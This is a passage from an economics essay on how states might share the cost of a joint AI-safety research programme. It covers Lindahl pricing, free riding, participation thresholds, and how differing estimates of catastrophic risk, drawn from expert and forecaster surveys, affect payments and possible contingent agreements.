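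A less demanding test is whether each state prefers the Lindahl agreement to no agreement. Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004), in *Lindahl vs. Cournot Nash*, split the move from no agreement to the Lindahl agreement into two steps. First, the states keep the programme at the size they would fund voluntarily but redivide its cost at Lindahl prices. Then the programme grows to the efficient size. The second step benefits every state, but the first hurts any state whose share of the cost rises.

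Under the new division, B pays 30 per cent of a programme it used to get for free, which costs it 1.8 billion dollars. Expanding the programme from 6 to 10 billion then gives B extra safety worth 1.53 billion to it for another 1.2 billion, a gain of 0.33 billion. B loses about 1.5 billion overall. A gains from both steps, and Buchholz and colleagues prove that any contributor whose share of the cost does not rise must be better off.

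Income matters because, among states with the same tastes, richer ones contribute more when payments are voluntary, so a poorer state can lose by moving to Lindahl prices. In the two-country case, satisfaction is private spending multiplied by the size of the public good. Suppose the countries have incomes of 55 and 35. Without an agreement they pay 25 and 5, so each has 30 left and enjoys a public good of size 30. At Lindahl prices, each pays half its income and the public good grows to 45. The richer country's satisfaction rises from 900 to about 1,240, but the poorer one's falls from 900 to about 790. Both countries gain only if each has between four ninths and five ninths of their combined income.

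For any set of tastes, some distributions of income make the Lindahl outcome better for everyone and others make it better for only one country. A country that cares little about the good is more likely to need a transfer before it will accept Lindahl prices. A state that doubts the dangers of AI would be in this position, as would C.

Adding more states helps with this test. With two states like A, two like B and two like C, the efficient programme would double to size 20 while the voluntary one stayed at 6. A state like B would have a net benefit of 5.99 billion dollars at Lindahl prices, compared with 5.38 billion without an agreement. But it could get 8.50 billion by staying out while the other five signed. The extra states make every state better off with the agreement than without one, but they also make it more tempting to be the only state that stays out.

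### Why climate simulations look more hopeful

In the comparison of seven rules for cutting emissions, and in the twelve-region model of Kallio and colleagues, every region did better at Lindahl prices than without an agreement. Not every climate model gives this result. Uzawa claimed that everyone gains under a Lindahl scheme with tradable permits, and Shiell claimed the same for an efficient allocation without transfers of money. Nishimura argues that neither claim holds in general, and that poor countries can lose when they stop free-riding on rich ones.

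Cheap first cuts limited free riding in the seven-rule comparison. A joint research programme for AI safety has no equivalent, at least for a state like C, for which the first billion is worth nothing unless others add to it. Both simulations also measured gains against having no agreement at all, and a region can gain a great deal by that measure and still prefer that the others sign without it.

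### Starting from what states would do anyway

Chen and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Collective action in an asymmetric world*, look for an efficient agreement that leaves no state worse off than the voluntary outcome. They think small states have the stronger bargaining position, and they find signs of this in countries' pledges before the 2015 Paris climate conference. Across 106 countries, those with larger economies promised bigger cuts per dollar of national income. The rank correlation was 0.34, but it fell to between 0.11 and 0.17 after controlling for other factors, including past emissions. Countries more exposed to climate damage did not promise more. The data cover promises rather than actual cuts, and to compare them Chen and Zeckhauser had to forecast what each country would have emitted otherwise.

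One solution, the cheap-riding efficient equilibrium, takes the voluntary contributions as given and applies Lindahl's method only to contributions beyond them. In the accompanying numerical example, one nation has four times the population of the other, and the cost of contributing rises steeply with the amount.

| | Large nation's contribution | Small nation's contribution | Large nation's payoff | Small nation's payoff |
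|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary outcome | 1.372 | 0.086 | −0.375 | 0.347 |
| Lindahl equilibrium | 1.414 | 0.354 | 0.279 | 0.070 |
| Cheap-riding efficient equilibrium | 1.624 | 0.209 | −0.215 | 0.432 |

(The payoffs include the logarithm of a small number, so a negative payoff does not mean that a nation would be better off with nothing.) The large nation contributes 16 times as much as the small one in the voluntary outcome, although it is only four times the size. The small nation would lose most of its payoff by moving to Lindahl prices, so it can credibly refuse. The outcome in the last row is also efficient, and both nations prefer it to the voluntary outcome. Chen and Zeckhauser also tried using the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two nations' gains, to divide the gain, and the contributions changed by less than 0.4 per cent.

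In the running example, A pays 8.4 billion dollars under the method, B pays 1.2 billion and C pays 0.4 billion, the same as with the Chander-Tulkens transfers. The Nash bargaining version gives all three the same gain of 0.37 billion, so A pays 8.7 billion, B 1.16 billion and C only 0.14 billion.

Chen and Zeckhauser concede that basing payments on strength of preference does not serve equity. Having states contribute work instead of money also wastes some resources. In their example, the last unit costs the large nation nearly twice as much as the small one, so the total cost would fall if the small nation did more and the large one paid for it.

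Setting the baseline from recent budgets would also give a state that expects an agreement a reason to cut its spending beforehand. If A could get its baseline recorded as 4 billion dollars instead of 6 billion, its final payment would fall from 8.4 billion to 7.6 billion. The states that already spend the most on AI safety would gain the most from cutting back.

### Agreements that need enough signatures

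Even with these payments, B and C would each gain by staying out if the other two states went ahead. B would get 5.84 billion dollars outside the agreement and 5.71 billion inside, while C would get 2.20 billion outside and 1.90 billion inside. Chen and Zeckhauser therefore add a rule that the agreement takes effect only if every state joins. Any refusal then brings back the voluntary outcome, which is worse for everyone, so each state does best by signing. The rule would not work with plain Lindahl shares, because B and C prefer the voluntary outcome to paying those shares.

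The others might not give up the programme if one state refused. If B refused, A and C could gain only 0.08 billion dollars a year between them by continuing, so they might well keep to the rule and cancel. If C refused, A and B would lose 0.65 billion a year by cancelling, so C can guess that they would continue without it. The less a state matters to the programme, the harder it is to believe that the others would cancel if it stayed out.

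A lower threshold avoids this. If the agreement takes effect once states with 90 per cent of the combined valuation have signed, both A and B must sign, but C need not. A and B would expand the programme from 6 to 9, with A paying 8 billion and B 1 billion, and both would be better off than without an agreement. C would pay nothing, but the three states' total net benefit would be only about 0.05 billion below the maximum, so letting the smallest states ride free may cost less than negotiating with them.

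Thresholds also give bargaining power to any state whose participation is needed to reach them. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases required ratification by industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States refused to ratify in 2001, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which was in a strong position to ask for favours.

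### Matching and deposits

States can also offer to match one another's contributions. In Chen and Zeckhauser's version, each state announces how much it would give if the others together gave some multiple of that amount, and the organiser looks for multiples that make all the offers consistent. They prove that the result is the Lindahl equilibrium. Matching therefore gives C a reason to contribute another dollar once it has joined, but B and C are still worse off than in the voluntary outcome. If the states match only contributions beyond the voluntary 6 billion dollars, they pay 8.4, 1.2 and 0.4 billion instead.

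Each state would gain by breaking its promise to match while the others kept theirs. At size 10, each matching dollar A spends buys it only 60 cents' worth of safety. Once B and C have paid their 1.6 billion, A would be 0.94 billion dollars better off if it cut its own payment from 8.4 to 4.4 billion. B could gain 0.82 billion and C 0.36 billion in the same way. Gerber and Wichardt, whom Chen and Zeckhauser cite, proposed that participants pay a deposit before contributions are due. A state would then keep its promise if defaulting would forfeit more than it saved. But someone has to hold the deposits, and a state can avoid the risk of forfeiture by not signing.

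### Withholding benefits from outsiders

Members of an agreement cannot stop outsiders from benefiting from a lower risk of catastrophe, but they can withhold other benefits. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would all adopt a carbon tax of at least 25 dollars a ton and put tariffs on imports from countries that stayed out. Chen and Zeckhauser note that such tariffs could provoke retaliation and break trade agreements. They also expect small states to refuse a common carbon tax, or to join only if the tax is set too low.

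For AI, members could reserve some of the tools of safety work for themselves, such as computing power, training for inspectors, or early access to warnings about new models. The benefits needed to persuade a state to join depend on how the states divide the cost. At Lindahl prices, membership would have to bring B an extra 1.93 billion dollars a year and C an extra 0.89 billion before they preferred it to being the only outsider. With the payments of 8.4, 1.2 and 0.4 billion, an extra 0.13 billion for B and 0.29 billion for C would be enough. Withholding benefits therefore works best when reluctant states already pay little under the agreement.

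Some benefits are dangerous to withhold. If members kept a software fix to themselves, criminals could take over unprotected computers in C and use them to attack hospitals in A. If they kept a testing method secret, a developer in C might release a model that the test would have caught. Withholding places on a governing board or time on shared computers is less risky, but a state with no AI industry may not want them.

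### Whether equal sacrifice makes agreements more stable

Fairer agreements might also last longer. Buchholz and colleagues, building on Hervé Moulin's work, measure a country's sacrifice as the amount of the public good it would give up to get its whole payment back. They prove that if an efficient agreement lies outside the core, the countries with the highest sacrifices can form a group that does better by leaving. An efficient agreement that spreads the sacrifices fairly equally lies in the core, so no group of countries can do better by leaving.

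Suppose that A pays 2 billion dollars, B 6 billion and C 2 billion. A's sacrifice is 2.8 units, while B and C each sacrifice 8.6. B and C would each lose by leaving alone, but together they could fund their own programme of size 4 with a net benefit of 1.55 billion, more than the 1.21 billion they get from the agreement. To prove the general result, Buchholz and colleagues start with any group that could gain by leaving. They remove the countries that would join only if the rest paid them, and add the outsiders that would willingly contribute. The resulting group consists of the countries with the highest sacrifices.

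The proof assumes that a group that leaves gets nothing from the countries it left behind. At Lindahl prices, A, B and C each sacrifice 6.3 units, and B and C still prefer the voluntary outcome. Equal sacrifice therefore protects an agreement against an overburdened group that sets up on its own, but not against a state that leaves to ride free. B and C do prefer the payments of 8.4, 1.2 and 0.4 billion to having no agreement, but under those payments A sacrifices 7.5 units and the other two sacrifice 3.3 each.

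## When valuations differ because risk estimates differ

A, B and C pay 8.4, 1.2 and 0.4 billion dollars respectively. A pays most because it values another dollar of safety spending most. It may have more to lose than B and C. But if the only difference is that A thinks a catastrophe is more likely, the three states may gain equally from the programme, and their different payments then reflect a disagreement about the facts.

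### The three parts of a valuation

An actor's valuation of a safety programme combines its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, the loss it would suffer and the effect it expects the spending to have. For actor $i$,

$$V_i(G) = \pi_i \times L_i \times f_i(G),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the chance, $L_i$ is the loss and $f_i(G)$ is the fraction of the expected loss that a programme of size $G$ averts.

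Suppose A, B and C would each lose 1,000 billion dollars in a catastrophe. They agree that a programme of size $G$ averts a fraction $0.1 \ln G$ of the expected loss, which is 23 per cent at size 10. They disagree only about the chance of a catastrophe in a given year, which A puts at 6 per cent, B at 3 per cent and C at 1 per cent. A therefore values the programme at $0.06 \times 1{,}000 \times 0.1 \ln G = 6 \ln G$, B at $3 \ln G$ and C at $\ln G$. These invented figures reproduce the running example, so the efficient size is again 10 and the Lindahl shares are 60, 30 and 10 per cent.

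If the three agreed on the chance, they would value the programme equally and have equal Lindahl shares. The chance they agreed on would affect only the size of the programme.

| Agreed chance of catastrophe | Efficient programme (billions of dollars a year) | Payment by each state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent (C's estimate) | 3 | 1 |
| 3.3 per cent (the average) | 10 | 3.3 |
| 6 per cent (A's estimate) | 18 | 6 |

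If every state uses the average risk estimate, the programme is the same size as when each uses its own, so the disagreement changes only who pays. This depends on the equal stakes. If C had 3,000 billion to lose and the others 1,000 billion each, the efficient size would be 12 with the states' own estimates and 16.7 with the simple average, because C would have the most to lose but the lowest risk estimate.

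A state can also have a low valuation because it expects the spending to do little to reduce the risk. A government that thought a catastrophe certain and unpreventable would pay nothing. If C put the risk at 6 per cent but thought the programme a sixth as effective as A does, its valuation would again be $\ln G$. Jones's estimates for the United States likewise depended heavily on the assumed effectiveness of the spending.

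### How far the estimates diverge

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) answered questions about catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as an AI-related event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The forecasters answered separately for a world where AI remains a capable assistant and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The table gives the experts' median answers.

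| Chance of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Two states could accept every number in this table and still have very different risk estimates. If one were sure that progress would be slow and the other that it would be rapid, their estimates for 2100 would be 2 and 10 per cent, and with equal stakes their Lindahl shares would be 17 and 83 per cent.

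AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its main question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round, the median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. About 10 per cent of the researchers it invited replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts' researchers think staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the sample came.

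The wording of the question does not seem to affect the result much. The 2023 survey randomly gave respondents one of three versions, one of them limited to the next hundred years, and the median for each was 5 or 10 per cent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Answers vary much more between respondents. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the December 2024 answers as 1, 10 and 25 per cent. If three states with equal stakes adopted those figures, their Lindahl shares would be 3, 28 and 69 per cent, a wider range than that of A, B and C.

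The two surveys measure different things. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about deaths, while AI Impacts also included a permanent loss of human control and set no deadline in its main question. Neither figure is based on a record of past catastrophes.

Discussion does not reliably close such gaps. In a 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes, 169 forecasters deliberated in four stages over several months. Afterwards, the domain experts estimated a 12 per cent chance that AI would kill more than 10 per cent of people by 2100, while the superforecasters estimated about 2 per cent.

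No government appears to have published a probability of this kind. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, more than two dozen countries, including the United States and China, recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In February 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration, but Britain objected that the text did too little on national security.

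Official positions like these combine a government's view of the danger with its view of what to do, and its actions may not match them. On 12 June 2026, the US government used an export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, the Forecasting Research Institute notes. Researchers keep the two views more separate, but they still differ on policy. Half of those in the AI Impacts survey put the risk at 10 per cent or more, yet 34 per cent said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster than it does now.

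### Why states would insist on their own estimates

If the organiser used the average of 3.3 per cent, C would pay 3.3 billion dollars for a programme it values at 2.3 billion. At A's estimate of 6 per cent, C would pay 6 billion for a programme it values at 2.9 billion. A government that signed such a treaty would have to tell its taxpayers that it was spending their money based on a forecast it did not believe.

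An agreement at C's estimate would not last either. With the programme at 3 billion dollars, A would judge that another dollar was worth 2 dollars to it and add 3 billion of its own.

The usual definition of efficiency also relies on each actor's own judgement, so the Lindahl outcome is efficient only by A, B and C's own estimates. To replace C's judgement, the organiser would have to know that C was wrong. It doesn't know that, because a quarter of researchers put the chance at 1 per cent or below. If the chance really is 1 per cent, the programme of size 10 is a waste, and only C gets at least as much as it pays.

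### A discount for being wrong

Under the benefit principle, people pay for what they receive, and A, B and C all receive the same protection. The table shows what each would gain from a programme of size 10 if each made their Lindahl payment, depending on the true chance of a catastrophe.

| True chance | Benefit to each state | A's net gain (pays 6) | B's net gain (pays 3) | C's net gain (pays 1) |
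|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 2.3 | −3.7 | −0.7 | 1.3 |
| 3.3 per cent | 7.7 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| 6 per cent | 13.8 | 7.8 | 10.8 | 12.8 |

C does best in every row. If A is right about the danger, C pays 1 billion dollars for protection worth 13.8 billion to it, because it underestimated the risk. The homeowner on the lake who minds mosquitoes least does benefit less from the spray than her neighbours, whereas C only believes that it benefits less from the programme.

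The discount also discourages a state from learning. Suppose C commissions a study and concludes from it that the chance is 3 per cent, not 1. If C publishes the study, its Lindahl payment rises from 1 to 3 billion, the programme grows from size 10 to 12, and C's net benefit at its new estimate is 4.5 billion. If C keeps the study secret, the programme stays at 10 and C's net benefit at that estimate is 5.9 billion. Publishing would therefore leave C 1.4 billion worse off, while A and B would gain about 1.6 billion between them.

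A state could also skip the study and pretend to doubt the risk. Lindahl prices based on reported valuations reward any understatement, but doubt is especially easy to fake. An auditor can't check what officials believe the way they can count a country's connected hospitals, and a finance minister who wants to sound sceptical can always find a respected researcher to quote.

The incentives also affect what states tell one another. A gains if C becomes more worried, so A has reason to publish alarming evidence and withhold reassuring evidence. C also has reason to withhold reassuring evidence from A. If C persuaded A to lower its estimate to 3 per cent, the programme would shrink from 10 to 7, and C would lose about 0.4 billion a year by its own reckoning, because A pays for most of the programme.

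### Agreement for incompatible reasons

States may also agree unanimously to an arrangement for reasons that cannot all be right. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. He argued that when people's disagreements about facts happen to offset their disagreements about values, their agreement is poor evidence that the arrangement is good.

In an extreme case, two states, X and Y, each pay $0.5 billion to set up an office that will hold a bet between them on whether AI progress will be rapid by 2030. X is 90 per cent sure that it will be and Y is 90 per cent sure that it won't, so they take opposite sides. The loser pays the winner $2.5 billion. After paying for the office, the winner is $2 billion ahead and the loser $3 billion behind, so each state expects to gain $1.5 billion. Both sign willingly, although together they are certain to lose the $1 billion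 that the office costs.

In 2014 the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler proposed a test to exclude such cases. A change counts as an improvement only if everyone involved prefers it on their own beliefs and there is also some single probability, which nobody has to hold, at which they would all prefer it. The wager fails this test because X gains on average only if the chance of rapid progress is above 60 per cent, and Y only if it is below 40 per cent.

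When the alternative is no programme at all, the Lindahl agreement passes the test that Gilboa and his co-authors designed to separate real gains from bets. C gains whenever the chance of a catastrophe is above 0.4 per cent, B whenever it is above 1.3 per cent and A whenever it is above 2.6 per cent. If all three believed the chance was 3 per cent, they would all still want the programme at those payments, so their consent is not spurious in Gilboa's sense. The test does not address whether a state that worries more should pay more for the same protection, so that objection to Lindahl pricing remains open.

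### When beliefs converge without an agreement

Persuading states to agree about the risk can backfire when contributions are voluntary, as Banerjee and Gravel (2019) show in *Contribution to a Public Good under Subjective Uncertainty*. The contributors in their model have identical tastes and means, and differ only in the probability they give to a state of the world in which contributing does a lot of good. Banerjee and Gravel call those who think it likely "optimists". A would be an optimist in this sense, since it expects spending to avert the most harm.

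They prove that people whose optimism is below some threshold contribute nothing, and that above it, more optimistic people contribute more. They also prove that total contributions never fall when someone becomes more optimistic and no one becomes less so.

They then consider what happens when beliefs move closer together but the average stays the same. In their example, Al Gore and Donald Trump start with probabilities of 1 and 0 that cutting emissions does much good, and after arguing they end at three quarters and one quarter. Gore now wants to give less and Trump wants to give more. If both were already contributing, the total rises under some further conditions. If Trump still gives nothing, the total falls because Gore gives less.

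In the running example only A contributes voluntarily, so the unfavourable case applies. If A and C discussed the risk until A's estimate was 5 per cent and C's was 2 per cent, the voluntary total would fall from 6 to 5 billion dollars. If all three adopted the average estimate, it would fall to 3.3 billion. The efficient total would remain 10 billion in both cases.

The further conditions concern how the cost of contributing grows. If the cost to each actor of giving one more unit equals the square of what it already gives, all three contribute, and the total rises slightly, from 2.99 to 3.11, when they all adopt the average estimate. If that cost equals the square root instead, the total falls from 3.58 to 3.22. Banerjee and Gravel describe the favourable case, in its simplest form, as one in which the extra cost rises ever more slowly, which looks like a slip because this calculation gives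 the opposite. Either effect is small next to the drop when the sceptic gives nothing.

### One estimate for everybody

States could ask a scientific panel to assess the risk, as climate negotiators do with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Much of that panel's work rests on measurements of temperature and sea level. A panel on AI catastrophe would have little to measure, so it would have to rely mostly on judgement.

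The size of the efficient programme would then depend heavily on which summary figure A, B and C used. If they adopted the AI Impacts median as though it were a yearly risk, it would be 30 billion dollars. It would be 15 billion with the 2023 median and 55 billion with the latest mean. Researchers' answers on related subjects also depend on the question. In the latest survey, they gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date for an even chance was 2098.

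Underestimating the risk costs more than overestimating it. If the true chance were 6 per cent and the panel reported 1 per cent, the group would build a programme of size 3 instead of 18 and lose about 17 billion dollars of net benefit a year. If the true chance were 1 per cent and the panel reported 6 per cent, it would lose about 10 billion. This gives the three states some reason to lean towards the higher figure, although it would not persuade C, which is fairly sure that the chance is 1 per cent.

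Asking AI systems to estimate the risk would probably not give officials a neutral figure. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and nine tenths answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. In 2023, the middle nine tenths of human researchers' answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. Kauk thinks the models probably echo published surveys and the choices developers made in training them. If so, a panel that consulted them would count the same opinions twice and lose the disagreement among them. Models from Chinese developers also gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones, which is another reason to doubt their neutrality.

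Averaging the states' own estimates needs no panel, but it gives them a reason to misreport. If the three split the bill equally, A would like the official estimate to be 6 per cent, B 3 per cent and C 1 per cent. B and C would both report zero to pull the average down, and A would report 18 per cent to bring it back to 6. C would then pay 6 billion dollars towards a programme of size 18. Using the middle report instead removes the incentive to misreport, as it did in the vote on the programme's size. The estimate would be B's 3 per cent and the programme would have size 9, although C would still expect to lose 0.8 billion.

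It is also unclear which average to take. *Who should we believe?* (Gollier, 2003) finds that a group that shares its risks efficiently, with members who can better absorb losses taking on more of them, should weight its members' opinions by the share of the risk each one bears. If A bore half of the group's risk and raised its estimate by a tenth, the group's estimate should rise by a twentieth. Someone whom the others fully insure should have no influence, since the outcome no longer affects them.

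The ordinary and geometric averages are efficient only in special cases. The ordinary average is efficient when everyone's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their wealth. The geometric average, which is the nth root of the product of n estimates, is efficient when everyone's satisfaction depends on wealth in the same way and their willingness to gamble a fixed sum does not change with their wealth. For estimates of 6, 3 and 1 per cent, the geometric average is 2.6 per cent, which would give a programme of size 7.9 instead of 10.

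Gollier also showed that the correct group probability can depend on the group's wealth and can fall outside the range of its members' estimates. His results are hard to apply here because they require that some members can insure others, and a catastrophe that strikes every state at once leaves none of them in a good position to pay.

### Promises that fall due when a warning sign appears

The states can also keep their separate estimates and make part of the payment depend on events. Suppose they agree on a warning sign, such as a serious accident of a defined kind. C thinks the chance that it will appear is 10 per cent, and A thinks it is 50 per cent. C promises to pay A 4 billion dollars if the sign appears. By C's estimate, the promise costs it 0.4 billion dollars on average. By A's estimate, the promise is worth 2 billion.

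In return, A could take over the 1 billion that C owes at Lindahl prices. C's expected cost would fall from 1 billion to 0.4 billion, and its net benefit would rise from 1.3 to 1.9 billion, just above the 1.8 billion it gets with no agreement. A would gain 1 billion by its own estimate. B would need a separate inducement, since it also prefers the voluntary outcome to its Lindahl payment.

This arrangement weakens the complaint that Lindahl pricing gives discounts for being wrong, because C would keep its discount only as long as events supported its scepticism. It also discourages feigned doubt. If C privately thought the sign as likely as A does, it would expect the promise to cost 2 billion and would rather pay the 1 billion now. An organiser could therefore offer every self-declared sceptic this choice and treat the answer as evidence of whether the doubt is sincere.

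A good sign to tie payments to is hard to find. It must be visible to everyone, hard to fake, and early enough that the money is still useful. The state that would receive the payment must also think the sign more likely than the state that would pay. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause 100 billion dollars of damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62 per cent among experts, 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among the public. A promise of 4 billion dollars tied to that event is worth about 2.5 billion to a state that thinks like the experts, while a state that thinks like the public would expect it to cost 1.4 billion, so they could strike a deal.

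A worried expert and a sceptical superforecaster could not both expect to gain from a deal in which the superforecaster pays the expert if an event smaller than a catastrophe happens. Superforecasters were much less worried than domain experts about a catastrophe in the 2022 tournament, but in the 2026 survey they gave slightly higher odds of the smaller event than experts did. The superforecaster would therefore expect to pay more often than the expert expected to collect.

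The pace of AI progress might be a better trigger, since the median expert's risk estimate for 2100 rises from 2 to 10 per cent if progress is rapid. It should be fairly clear by 2030 whether progress is rapid. Alternatively, payments could rise with the FBI's annual total of reported cybercrime losses, which was nearly 21 billion dollars in 2025. The median expert expects 46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and 70 billion if it is rapid. But reported losses also depend on how many victims complain and on many factors unrelated to catastrophe.

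A warning sign may also fail to change anybody's mind. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptical and worried forecasters looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring their estimates closer together. The estimates of a typical pair were 22.7 percentage points apart, and one of the best questions they found was expected to narrow the gap by about 1.2 points. If C is like those sceptics, it would owe its 4 billion after the sign appeared and still think the programme was worth very little to it. It would feel that it had lost a bet and might look for reasons not to pay.

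### Selling the benefit to those who believe in it

Bruegger and Schonmann (2007), in *Public Goods, Uncertainty and Contingent Claims*, designed a more complete scheme of this kind for a project that would benefit everyone equally if it worked. In their example, a group of shop owners is deciding whether to enlarge a car park. An organiser sells claims that pay out according to the extra sales, and uses the money to pay for the building work. Once the car park is open, every shop gives part of its extra revenue to the claim holders.

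Suppose a project costs 3 billion dollars and is worth 4 billion to each of three states, A, B and C, if it works, and nothing if it fails. A thinks the chance of success is 60 per cent, B 20 per cent and C 10 per cent. If each had to pay 1 billion, B and C would vote against it. Instead, the organiser sells three claims at 1 billion each. If the project works, each state hands over 2 billion, half of its benefit, and each claim pays out 2 billion. A expects 1.2 billion from each claim, so it buys all three. B and C pay nothing unless the project succeeds, and then they still keep 2 billion each, so they vote in favour.

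The budget always balances, and a sceptic can never end up worse off than without the project. Bruegger and Schonmann prove that if everyone agreed on the expected benefit, the scheme would fund only projects worth more than they cost. When people disagree, an enthusiast may fund a bad project, but it bears most of the loss.

The scheme works only if someone can measure the benefit, as its proposers acknowledge. Shops can measure extra sales from their accounts. But if ten years pass without an AI catastrophe, A will say that the programme prevented one, C will say that none was coming, and the organiser will have no way to decide how much each state owes.

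### Betting on the catastrophe itself

A promise to pay after human extinction is worthless, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. Even after a lesser catastrophe, one that killed a tenth of humanity, the loser of a bet might have no working treasury. The promises above therefore have to depend on signs that appear before a catastrophe.

The worried party can get round the problem by being paid first. C could pay an extra 1 billion dollars now, and A could promise to repay it with a premium at the end of the year if there has been no catastrophe. A thinks there is a 94 per cent chance that it will have to repay, so it would offer up to 1.064 billion. C thinks the chance is 99 per cent, so it would accept anything above 1.010 billion. The gap is about five cents on the dollar before interest, and C's doubts about whether A would repay could easily use that up.

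Many people dislike the idea of governments betting on disasters. In 2003 the Pentagon dropped a planned market in forecasts about the Middle East a day after two senators attacked it as betting on terrorism. There are also practical objections. A state that will receive 4 billion dollars if an accident happens has slightly less reason to prevent it, and a state that will have to pay has a reason to cover it up. C would also owe the money when it most needed to protect itself.

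Economists who accept Mongin's argument have a deeper objection. Taken alone, C's promise fails the test that Gilboa and his co-authors proposed, because at any single probability one state's expected gain is the other's expected loss. Defenders can reply that insurance contracts also move money between parties, that states have a right to act on their own forecasts, and that the promise may secure C's signature. But the two states expect to gain 1.6 billion dollars between them from the promise, and C's signature adds only about 0.05 billion a year to what the group gets from the programme. A and C cannot both be right about how likely the sign is, and almost all of the apparent gain comes from that disagreement.
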